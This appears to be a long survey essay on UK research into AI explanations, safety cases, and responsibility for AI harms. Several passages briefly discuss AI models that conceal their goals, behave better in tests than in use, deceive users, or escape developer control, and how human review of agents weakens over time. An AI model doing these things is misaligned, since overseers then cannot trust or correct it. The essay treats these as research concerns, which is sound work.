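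Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that drove its choice. They had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. They used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each quality, and could then predict 80% of its new choices. The quality a model named as most important was the one with the largest estimated weight only 61% of the time. The match was also 61% when the model scored each quality separately, much as the argumentative method does.

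Some of the mismatches were close calls between two qualities, but the model's stated reason was often not the one that mattered most. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one quality at a time from the description. Removing the quality they had estimated to matter most changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the quality the model had named.

Freedman and Toni reply that separate scoring still gives more consistent answers when the order of the information changes. They see it more as a "stable and contestable scaffold" for making decisions than as a view into the model. In the group's systems, the verdict does follow from the arguments and scores shown, however those were produced. This is a good defence for many purposes. An appeal court, for example, reviews the reasons a judge gave without knowing what else the judge was thinking.

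The defence is weaker against a bias spread over many small judgements. A model could score every argument in favour of applicants from one district slightly too low, and no applicant would see a single number worth disputing. Somebody would have to compare many cases to notice. The group works on this problem separately. *Argumentative debates for transparent bias detection*, a 2026 paper listed by Imperial College London, examines groups' chances of success among similar cases. Finding out what produced a score inside the model requires research on the internal workings of language models.

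### Advice that survives retraining

Counterfactual explanations describe what change would have led to a different result, for instance that the bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been higher. They don't explain how the model reached its decision. If the bank retrains its model while the applicant is working towards that income, the higher income may no longer be enough.

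Suppose a bank adds twice an applicant's income, in tens of thousands of pounds, to their years in the job, and lends at a score of 10 or more. Someone with £30,000 and two years scores 8 and is refused. The smallest sufficient raise is to £40,000, which gives exactly 10. If retraining then lowers both weights by 0.1, to 1.9 and 0.9, the same person scores 9.4 and the bank refuses again. With an income of £44,000 they would still score 10.16, so advice to reach that income holds for any change of up to 0.1 in either weight, but it requires the applicant to earn £4,000 more.

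Toni's group does this for neural networks. It replaces each weight with a range and computes the lowest output that any network within those ranges can give, much like the interval bounds that verifiers use. If that output still means approval, the advice works for all of those networks. Researchers in this field commonly assume a limit on how far the weights can move, according to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey by Jiang, Leofante, Rago and Toni. Some limit is necessary because no advice can remain valid under arbitrarily large changes, as *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) points out.

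In practice, retraining can change a network by more than the limit. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six methods, including the group's RNCE, on small networks they had changed in eight ways. Small shifts in the weights altered about 1% of a network's predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered about 5%. RNCE's advice still stayed valid for 98% to 99% of the retrained or redesigned networks. Kostrzewa and Zięba stress that the proof doesn't guarantee this result, which reflects how they retrained the networks. RobX, a rival method with no such proof, did slightly better.

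LAPACE, a newer method from the group, produces a path of options, from small changes to ones that bring the person closer to a typical successful case, according to the summary on Imperial College London's list. Even with these options, the applicant learns only what would change the decision, such as earning £44,000, and not whether the bank was right to require it. Leofante and colleagues therefore think counterfactuals offer little basis for contesting decisions.

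### Whether people decide better

There isn't much evidence yet that disputable explanations lead to better decisions. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations of their argumentative models in 2024, but in their 2026 paper on trained scores they still left to future work the question of whether the explanations "aid human decision-making".

The closest evidence comes from several 2025 studies on Imperial College London's list. In a small legal study, experts reviewed 20 explanations from an argumentative model and found the arguments on the correct side sound and faithful to the legal text in 17 of them. This is an encouraging sign of the arguments' quality, but the experts weren't using them to make decisions. In an industrial study, people solved workforce scheduling problems faster and more accurately with the group's tool and its explanations than with conventional manual methods.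 That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations rather than the software itself.

Two other studies are less encouraging. When members of the public and medical students saw explanations of a cancer-risk calculator, the format often affected their understanding and trust more than the content did. People may therefore trust a clearly written argument even if it is a bad one. In a study of forecasting, discarding predictions that conflicted with the forecaster's own arguments improved accuracy, but users generally did not keep their predictions consistent with their arguments. People who change an argument's score may not expect the verdict that the formula then gives.

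Outside Imperial, *GroundWork* (2026) reports a study in which experts built arguments with a language model. Similar-looking diagrams came from quite different reasoning and different divisions of work between the expert and the model, so a tidy diagram is poor evidence that a person has thought the matter through. A better test would give people a mixture of right and wrong verdicts and count how many of each they overturned. If they overturned right verdicts as readily as wrong ones, being able to contest a decision would not make it any safer.

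## Building the case that a whole machine is safe: autonomous systems research

Proofs and explanations usually concern one component, but accidents tend to involve several. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer drove, and relied instead on a person behind the wheel, who was looking at a phone. A better classifier, the factory braking or an attentive driver might each have saved her.

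Safety engineers therefore study the whole vehicle, robot or vessel, together with its operators and surroundings. How good a neural network has to be depends on what the rest of the system does with its output. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of cancer screening, where the requirements depend partly on how closely an independent clinician checks the result. They also warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, can make such a check less effective than it appears.

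### From a claim to the remaining doubt

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil, military aviation and several other industries now use it too.

Suppose a company wants to run a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse where people work. The robot's safety case starts with a claim, such as "the robot is acceptably safe in this warehouse, at walking pace, among trained staff". The claim specifies the setting, so the case wouldn't cover the same robot in a supermarket.

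The argument then breaks the claim into smaller ones: that the engineers have found the serious hazards, that the robot stops before it reaches a person, and that a bumper switch cuts the motors if the camera fails. The engineers give evidence for each, such as a stopping test, a proof about the neural network or a training record. They also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim, because a stopping test on dry concrete, for example, is good evidence only if the floor stays dry.

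Some doubt always remains, for example about spilled oil. Engineers first try to remove a hazard, then to make it less likely or less severe, and they write down whatever risk is left. The usual British standard is that the risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for it can accept it once reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Engineers keep revising the safety case from the first designs until the company scraps the robot.

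### Adding a neural network

AMLAS, from the University of York, adapts this method to components that learn from data. It has six stages, and Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the first two with a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

In the first stage, engineers decide what the car needs from the component. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The second stage turns this into a measurable requirement. The network marks each pedestrian with a rectangle, which may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that contains the whole person. Developers then collect suitable data, train the network, verify it and test it inside the car. If a stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one. At the end of each stage, they fill in a template argument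 with their own evidence.

The second stage is a good place to look for mistakes, because a network can meet every written requirement and still be dangerous if the list is incomplete. For example, a network that misses a pedestrian altogether draws no rectangle and so doesn't break the 10% rule. The developers need a separate requirement for missed pedestrians.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence, which is a lot of work for one component. AMLAS also takes the safety requirements for the whole car as given, so another safety case has to justify them. It was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before use, so it doesn't cover machines that keep learning in service.

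### Thirty thousand uses, and then an update

Some of the evidence is statistical. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a delivery robot fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000. If the robot failed at exactly that rate, it would complete any one trip safely with probability 0.9999, and n trips in a row with probability 0.9999ⁿ. The tests need to make such a run of luck unlikely, with a chance of no more than 5%:

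0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

The company therefore needs about 30,000 trips without a failure. Ten thousand would be far too few, since a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would complete that many without a failure 37% of the time. If one trip does fail, the total needed rises to about 47,000. The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent and resemble those the robot will make in service, so 30,000 trips in dry weather would be little evidence of how often it fails on ice.

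A hundred robots making ten trips a day each would need a month to collect this evidence. If the company then updates the software, it strictly has to start counting again, because the earlier trips tested a different system. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that an update affects only one part of the program and keep the evidence for the rest. Retraining a neural network usually changes weights throughout it. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's experiments, retraining altered about 5% of predictions, or 500 in 10,000. Many of those changes may have been improvements, but a change on that scale could easily hide a failure rate of one in 10,000.

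The company can replay recorded trips through the new software, which is much quicker than driving them again. This catches some faults but can't replace new trips, because if the new software turns left where the old software turned right, the recording won't contain what the robot would see next. The company could also release the update to a few robots first. In a sensible safety case, it would include these precautions and explain how much of the old evidence still counts.

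### An underwater robot at Liverpool

Like Lomuscio, Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool started with proofs, and in 2017 his group published one of the first algorithms for verifying deep neural networks. His university page calls exact proof the "gold standard" but adds that it doesn't scale to networks in production. The group has since moved towards statistical guarantees and safety cases for whole systems.

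Its most detailed example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and wind-farm cables. Dong, Huang and colleagues built the robot's safety case in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), working with researchers at Heriot-Watt, Imperial and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The robot carried out its missions in a simulator.

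The researchers first asked what would happen if each flow of information between the robot's parts were late, wrong or missing. For instance, a wrong label passed from the object detector to the route planner could send the robot too close to a pipeline or into it. Possible remedies include acoustic guidance and keeping the greatest safe distance when the robot is uncertain.

They then used a fault tree, a diagram of how part failures can combine to cause an accident. Suppose a collision requires both a wrong label, which happens on one dive in 100, and a failure of the acoustic backup, which happens on one in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the robot collides on one dive in 100,000. A power fault that affected both systems would make this estimate far too low. Engineers can also work backwards from a tolerable collision rate to find how reliable the object detector has to be.

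Measuring that reliability takes more than counting mistakes on a set of test images, because some conditions are more common than others. If a fraction pᵢ of the images the robot meets are of type i, and it gets a fraction eᵢ of those wrong, its overall error rate is

λ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ.

Suppose an underwater robot mislabels 0.1% of images in clear water and 2% in murky water. At a site where the water is clear 90% of the time, its overall error rate is 0.29%. At a site where the water is clear only half the time, the same robot with the same software has an error rate of 1.05%.

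Dong and colleagues apply this idea to small regions around individual images. For each region, they estimate what share of slightly altered images the network gets wrong, and weight the region by how often the robot is likely to encounter such images. Lomuscio's verifiers check whether any altered image in the region gets a wrong answer, which is a much stricter test. The Liverpool team thinks the share is more useful in practice because every real application tolerates some risk.

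In a simple test problem with two numbers per input, the weighting raised the error rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the mistakes lay where inputs were most common. The team also tried its method on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training the network to resist small changes cut its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. The researchers concluded that such training can make a network less reliable overall, although it had helped with the underwater robot.

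Their safety case has large gaps, most of which they point out themselves. It covers how the robot labels objects but not how it locates or tracks them, or whether it detects them in time. It assumes that the collected images represent what the robot will meet. It also assumes that errors in different regions are independent, which the team calls "hard to justify in practice". The researchers could not set a firm target for the whole robot either. They wanted to compare it with human divers and remote operators, but there was too little data on how often those people fail.

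### Persuasion and proof

A critic could say that a safety case is designed to persuade. The people who write it usually want to use the machine, and they choose the evidence. A long, well-organised argument can also look convincing even if it has a major gap.

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people involved assumed that a type that had flown for decades must be safe. Engineers call this sort of exercise "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases for advanced AI have bad effects on how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting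 evidence.

Defenders reply that a safety case states its assumptions openly, so other people can challenge them. The Liverpool team, for example, assumes that its images are representative, and someone who has worked at sea can ask whether they include water full of silt after a storm. An accuracy figure alone gives that person much less to question. Proofs need supporting arguments too, since someone still has to show that the proved property is the right one and that the simplified physics is close enough to the real thing.

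This is a good reply, but it depends on a critic having enough time, independence and power to stop the machine. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, but they also have strict regulators, so it is hard to say which of the two has made them safe. One proposed alternative is a "risk case", which would set out a system's dangers instead of arguing that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

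### The £33 million programme

UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme (TAS) brought engineers together with lawyers, social scientists and the organisations that would have to judge safety arguments. It cost £33 million, of which £12 million went to a central hub, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). Southampton led the hub with King's College London and Nottingham, and it ran from September 2020 to August 2024.

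Most of the remaining money went to research groups called nodes, which received just over £3 million each. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists the first six.

| Node | Lead university | First leader |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Shane Windsor |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | Subramanian Ramamoorthy |
| Resilience | York | Radu Calinescu |
| Security | Lancaster | Neeraj Suri |
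| Trust | Heriot-Watt | Helen Hastie |
| Verifiability | Leicester | Mohammad Reza Mousavi |

A seventh strand dealt with responsibility. The hub also offered grants of £50,000 to £150,000 for year-long projects, and especially wanted them to involve the social sciences, arts and humanities. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) lists results as varied as a system for routing electric cars, a robot that helps teach autistic children and a jazz quartet with three AI players. York worked with local hospitals on DAISY, a prototype robot-assisted system for assessing patients in accident and emergency departments.

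The security node published the clearest figures on its output. Its final report, TAS-S (2024), records that by October 2024 the node's 34 members had produced 62 publications, which had been cited 219 times, or about 3.5 times each. The members also contributed to ISO 39003, an international standard on ethics for automated vehicles, and launched a cybersecurity company, Mindgard. Citation counts are weak evidence of safety, and many of the papers were too recent to have been cited more. The standard may matter more in the long run, since manufacturers can design vehicles to meet it.

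No permanent institute replaced the programme. Its hub director, Sarvapali Ramchurn, went on to lead Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a broader national programme. York now has a UKRI-funded doctoral centre in safe AI, where Feakins and colleagues work. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that getting methods from TAS and similar programmes into mainstream industry "remains a significant challenge". It adds that many AI professionals see governance as a burden, and that audits cost more than smaller firms can easily afford.

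### Writing the rules along with the machine at Edinburgh

Ramamoorthy's TAS Governance Node at Edinburgh received £3.2 million to study how to govern machines that make decisions. Its main idea was that rules for autonomous systems must be "co-designed with the systems themselves". For example, a regulator investigating a crash can only use what the car recorded, so somebody has to decide what it should record before the manufacturer builds it. Software updates are another reason to plan early. An update may replace the software a regulator approved within a month, so the regulator would need some right to examine later versions.

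The node combined computer scientists with lawyers, ethicists and ethnographers, who observe how people work. Five other universities took part. Design Informatics' *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation* lists outside partners including the Civil Aviation Authority, BAE Systems, Nvidia and Adelard, a consultancy that specialises in safety cases.

Some of its research was on specification, which is also where AMLAS is weakest. Ramamoorthy and researchers from other nodes compared the problems of specifying trustworthy behaviour in several kinds of autonomous system. According to the University of Bristol's summary of their paper, uncertainty about a machine's environment makes these problems worse. The rule "give way to pedestrians" doesn't settle what a car should do when someone is standing at the kerb, looking at a phone. The engineer has to balance safety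 against delay in choosing how likely that person must be to step out before the car slows down. Edinburgh's approach treats this choice as a matter for regulators and the public as well as engineers.

The node also looked at accountability. Stuart Anderson, Edinburgh's professor of dependable systems, chaired a session at the 2024 showcase on whether the people accountable for medical AI have the knowledge and skills to manage its weaknesses. The Uber crash illustrates the problem, because prosecutors charged the driver, who had not made the decision to disable the factory brakes or chosen how the software would respond to a changing label. The node's work also drew on Bhargavi Ganesh's doctoral research at Edinburgh on how regulation, organisations and professions might close such gaps in accountability.

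It is harder to say what changed as a result. The node planned to influence regulators through guidance and detailed models, and Anderson and Ramamoorthy helped write the TAS Hub (2023) response to proposals for regulating AI. But a consultation response doesn't show that any rule changed. Still, design choices are easy to change early on, which is a reason to involve regulators then, whatever this project achieved.

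### Models without a fixed use

Frontier AI developers have borrowed the safety case. AISI made it a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention it in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues at York argue that this work uses the term but omits much of the method. Developers typically test a finished model, fail to find a dangerous ability and conclude that they can release it. Feakins and colleagues say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

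They sketch a different safety case for two dangers: a model that conceals its real goals, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the developer would have to show what it did during training, at release and afterwards. It might remove some relevant material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards, and then record the remaining risk and who accepted it. This would give outsiders more to examine than a list of test results, and give the developer a reason to change the training, which is hard to do once the model is finished.

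Some parts of the method are hard to apply to general-purpose models. A traditional safety case relies on a defined range of operating conditions, but RAi UK points out that these models have a "vast, unpredictable range of potential uses". There is therefore no stable set of frequencies to put into the Liverpool formula. Users also look for inputs that make a model misbehave, so a random sample of ordinary conversations is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. A model that conceals its goals might also behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

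A failure rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but a model that answered a billion requests a day at that rate would fail 100,000 times a day. To show a rate below one in a billion, someone would have to check about three billion answers and find no failures. Engineers usually rate a risk by combining its probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that this does not work if a failure could end civilisation, because the severity is then effectively infinite, however small the probability. They propose the rule that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Someone would still have to decide when the cost of reducing a risk further is grossly disproportionate, and frontier AI has no settled standards for this.

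Huang is working on rare failures with money from the Alignment Project, which AISI leads. One technique, already used in the underwater study, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a one-in-a-million failure takes six steps, and each step happens in one in ten of the cases that reach it, a tester can estimate the six probabilities separately and multiply them. With 1,000 samples per step, that takes 6,000 tests instead of several million. But the tester needs a way to measure how close each case is to failure. This is fairly easy for an image that is about to be mislabelled, and much harder for an agent that might deceive its user, which is one of the behaviours Huang's project covers.

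The method works better when a general-purpose model has a narrow job. A hospital that uses a language model only to draft scan reports can specify the scans, the staff and the checks, and build a safety case around them. The hospital would have to limit what the model can do and revisit the case whenever the supplier changes the model.

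## Asking who should answer for AI: Edinburgh's ethics centre, BRAID and Responsible AI UK

A safety case records who accepted a risk, but that person may never meet anyone the machine harms. Researchers in responsible AI see this distance as a large part of the danger. They think most harm comes from companies, police forces and hospitals that use AI without anyone having to answer for the results. Making a model more accurate helps less than it should if nobody has to correct its remaining mistakes. These researchers count the humanities and social sciences as part of safety research because lawyers, philosophers and historians studied power and accountability long before AI existed.

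### Moral skill and the talk of extinction

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, worked out much of the theory behind this position. Her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues* starts from Aristotle's idea that people become patient or brave through practice, much as they learn an instrument. New technology changes what people practise, so it can change their character. Someone who looks after a sick parent, for example, learns to notice what another person needs. If a robot did all the caring, the parent might be comfortable, but the son or daughter would lose that practice. Vallor calls the result moral deskilling. Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves* quotes her warning that it happens when automated reasoning "crowds out our own opportunities to practice moral and political reasoning".

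*The AI Mirror*, her 2024 book, applies the argument to machine learning. Models learn from records of what people have said and done, so she compares them to mirrors that reflect the past, including its prejudices. The models are a poor guide to unprecedented crises. A review of the book in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* quotes her asking who would climb an unfamiliar mountain "while looking in a mirror that is pointing behind you".

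There is better evidence that people lose technical skills. Researchers in Poland reported in 2025 that doctors at four clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22% of those done without AI afterwards. Moral judgement may fade in the same way, but it is much harder to measure, and people who hand over one task may still practise it in others.

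Vallor thinks that warnings about all-powerful machines draw attention away from such losses. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, a 2024 essay, she describes putting this to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who fears that people will lose control of "superhuman" AI. Bengio uses the word for systems that outperform humans on a vast array of tasks. Vallor objects that this definition treats a person as a machine for completing tasks and leaves out love, play and moral judgement. She fears that people who accept this picture will stop valuing their own judgement. She thinks the danger comes from people and finds this hopeful, because people can also resist it.

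Vallor's argument is stronger against the word "superhuman" than against the warning. She agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it. A system can also do great damage without an inner life. The program that steered a boat in circles had none and still pursued the wrong goal. AI systems have become far more capable since she wrote the essay. But even a very capable system depends, at least at first, on people who decide to give it access and authority, and her work is about those people.

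### A misdiagnosis and the people behind it

Suppose a company develops a diagnostic system, a hospital buys it, and a doctor checks a sample of its results every month. A patient uploads some blood tests, gets the wrong diagnosis and is permanently disabled as a result. The company could not have predicted this error, the hospital chose a system that makes fewer mistakes than its own staff, and the doctor never saw the patient's results.

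Philosophers usually hold people responsible for a harm only if they could have known about it and had some control over it. Nobody here clearly meets both conditions, and it makes no sense to blame the software. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. One could blame the hospital for using a system it knew was unpredictable, but if the system does make fewer mistakes, refusing to use it would harm more patients.

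In *Find the Gap* (2024), Vallor and Vierkant use a very similar case to argue that knowledge and control are not the main problem. A human doctor who misses a disease may have no idea why she missed it. Psychological experiments suggest that people often don't know the real reasons for what they do, although researchers dispute some of those findings. The patient can still hold the doctor responsible, because the doctor has to face the patient and may lose her reputation or her job.

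On this view, blame is partly a form of training. Vallor and Vierkant compare being responsible to mountain biking, a skill that people have to keep up. People stay responsible because others react to what they do. The automated diagnosis breaks this link because the software feels nothing, and each of the many people behind it played such a small part that the patient's anger may affect none of them. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

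They also separate answering for a harm from being at fault. If another driver dents a borrowed car, the borrower is not to blame but still owes the owner an explanation and help with the police report. Similarly, the hospital could owe the patient an apology and better checks even if nobody there did anything wrong.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a gap. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. The company, the hospital and the doctor might all be responsible, and the difficulty would be dealing with all of them. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the problem to two older ones: harms with many contributors, and the responsibility of groups. That seems largely right, since a patient who takes a contaminated drug also faces a long chain of companies. But unlike the drug, AI can also remove the doctor the patient used to see in person.

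One remedy is to name a senior person who must answer for each system, as British banking rules have done for parts of a bank's business since 2016. That person needs real power over the system. Otherwise the institution can easily blame whoever was nearest, as happened to the driver in the Uber case.

### The Edinburgh centre and BRAID

Vallor directs Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures, which studies the ethical, legal and social effects of AI and trains researchers. "Technomoral" is her term for the way technology and moral habits shape each other. The University of Edinburgh says it was the first UK university to set up a dedicated centre for AI ethics and data.

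Vallor also leads a national programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), with Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data. AHRC funds it, and its partners are the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. BRAID's *Bridging Responsible AI Divides* gives the budget as £15.9 million for 2022 to 2028. An earlier figure of £3.5 million covers only part of this. The programme will now run until May 2029, according to UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*.

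BRAID's fellowships place arts and humanities researchers with organisations that make, use or oversee AI. A round in 2024 cost £2.4 million and had 17 fellows, or about £140,000 each, according to Carter's *New £2.4M Initiative Pairs Researchers, Firms for Responsible AI Use*. The hosts set some of the questions. The University of Edinburgh's *Academics and industry unite for responsible AI* reports that Microsoft Research asked how to create "joyful and empowering experiences with AI", and that the Scottish Parliament asked how to help its members respond to the technology. In 2025 a partnership with the British Academy added seven fellows who work with government departments and agencies, according to the Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*.

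The fellowships have mostly produced research and advice for the hosts. UKRI has counted 25 fellowships so far and names partners such as Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, but gives no example of a product or policy that a fellow changed. The lack of examples makes the funding hard to defend to a sceptic, though it doesn't prove that the fellows achieved little, because the effects of good advice often go unrecorded.

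The more visible parts of BRAID include ten six-month projects, costing £2.2 million, which worked out what responsible AI would mean in policing, education and other sectors. Seven commissioned artworks went on show at Edinburgh's festivals in August 2025. The three-year demonstrator projects that began in January 2025 should give the best evidence, because each must test a change in a real setting.

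### Seventy tools in the justice system

Responsible AI UK, Ramchurn's successor to the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, has a broader scope. UKRI put £31 million into it in 2023. Its publications cover topics from remote surgery to robots that guide museum visitors. It calls its largest projects keystones.

One of them, PROBabLE Futures, studies AI in policing and the courts. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, leads the project, which involves five other universities. Northumbria's own web pages give its budget as both £3.4 million and £4.2 million. Oswald worries that a person could go to prison because someone in one part of the justice system treated an uncertain result from a tool in another part as fact.

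The team first had to find out which tools the authorities use, because no public list existed. It found 70 in England and Wales, of which 27 were live and about 34 were in trials, according to Northumbria University. Commercial suppliers provided just over half. The team also interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers and suppliers. It concluded that AI was already useful for jobs such as transcription and redaction when forces had chosen it for a clear purpose and tested it properly. But the required human review of its output often existed in name only.

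The researchers warn that better tools can make this worse, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a tool gets 100 in every 1,000 witness statements badly wrong, and wary officers catch 90% of those. Ten bad statements get through. If a new tool gets only 10 in 1,000 badly wrong, but officers trust it and catch just 10% of those, nine get through, almost as many as before. The warning is based on interviews, not measured error rates, so the real effect could be much smaller.

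Errors also build up when one tool feeds another. If separate tools transcribe, translate and summarise interviews, and each gets 95% of them right, all three steps go right for only about 86% of interviews (0.95³).

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, looked at what such errors could do to a case. They listed 15 police tasks that language models could take on, 17 risks and 42 examples of possible effects. A false detail that a model adds to a witness statement can make a weak case look strong enough to charge. In a strong case, the defence may spot the detail and use it to discredit an honest witness. In magistrates' courts, which finish over 90% of criminal cases, the people who rule a piece of evidence inadmissible also decide the verdict, and they may find it hard to forget what they saw.

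In November 2025 the project held a workshop with police leaders and the Home Office on how to test these tools. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants distrusted the usual measure for transcripts, the word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Dropping "not" from "I did not hit him" gives an error rate of 20%, the same as dropping "um" from "Um, I saw him leave". The researchers therefore want experts to judge how serious each error is.

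Participants preferred summaries of police video written as timestamped bullet points. A polished narrative reads better, but it encourages officers to accept the model's account, while timestamps let them find and watch the moment described. The change is cheap, and a force could ask any supplier for it. But the preference came from a discussion, and someone should test whether bullet points help officers catch more mistakes.

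### The football match that never happened

An example of what worried the project had already occurred in Birmingham. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave local safety officials a report on the risks of letting Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters attend a match at Aston Villa. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The officials' decision to keep the supporters out caused a national row.

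The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that one person had made the mistake. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that he later apologised and said the mistake came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* reports that he had also denied using AI when inspectors investigated, while someone else at the force told them that Copilot had invented the match.

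Microsoft made the tool, the force let staff use it, and someone copied its answer into a report. Assigning responsibility here doesn't require a new philosophical theory, since anyone could have looked up the fixture. The force's leaders didn't know, or didn't establish, how their own report was produced.

The invented match was only one of the faults. The chief inspector found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already wanted, according to the Commons statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2026). Officers spoke to Dutch police about a match with violence but not to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully. A better language model would not have fixed that problem, which is much of the reason to study the institution as well as the software.

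PROBabLE Futures has had some influence on policing. The College of Policing published the project's checklist for responsible AI, which went to every UK force. The project also called for public registers of AI tools. PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, promised one, with a first version due in autumn 2026. Neither step shows that officers now check outputs more carefully.

### Audits by outsiders, and work on the models

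Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads another keystone project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM). Specialists do most audits of AI, and her team wants the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions to do them too. In February 2026 the team released a free tool for this.

An organisation starts the audit and invites participants. Each participant chooses what the system should be able to do, tests it and passes or fails it. A patient might fail an appointment-booking system because it can't handle a request for an interpreter, which an engineer may never have thought to try. The organisation then collects the results and can draw up an action plan, according to the University of Sheffield's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy*.

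This approach suits faults that are visible to people. Like Imperial's explanations, which people can dispute, it is less useful against a bias that shows only across many cases. The organisation also decides what to do if the system fails the audit, so participants can give their views but have no power to stop the system. A regulator or a buyer could supply that power by asking for the results.

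Maria Liakata leads the third large project, AdSoLve, at Queen Mary University of London. It deals with the weaknesses of language models in medicine and other sensitive work. The 2026 papers listed in Responsible AI UK's *PROBabLE Futures* include work on answering questions from patients' records, diagnosing diseases of the blood vessels in the leg, and tracking changes in people's mental health through their social media posts. Two others concern steering, which means adjusting the numbers inside a network while it runs to change its output. One uses steering to make image generators fairer.

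### Slow harms and sudden ones

Many technical researchers would say this work is worthwhile but doesn't address the most serious risks. A checklist for the police doesn't make a model less deceptive, and knowing whom to blame would help little if an AI system escaped its developer's control.

Some of this research, such as AdSoLve, tries to change models, but most of BRAID and PROBabLE Futures does not. Loss of control is also a particular difficulty for Vallor and Vierkant, who argue that people become more responsible because others hold them to account for what went wrong. A hospital can learn from a misdiagnosis and treat later patients better, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from it. A company that has had to answer for small failures may plausibly take more care over large ones, but applying their account to loss of control would depend heavily on that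 assumption.

The findings on human review are more directly useful, because many plans for controlling powerful AI rely on people to check what it does. If police officers stop reading a transcription tool's output carefully, a developer's staff may do the same with the records of an agent that has behaved well for months.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed a more ambitious reply while at Edinburgh, before moving to Carnegie Mellon University. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive route, a single very powerful system causes the catastrophe abruptly. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society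 until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

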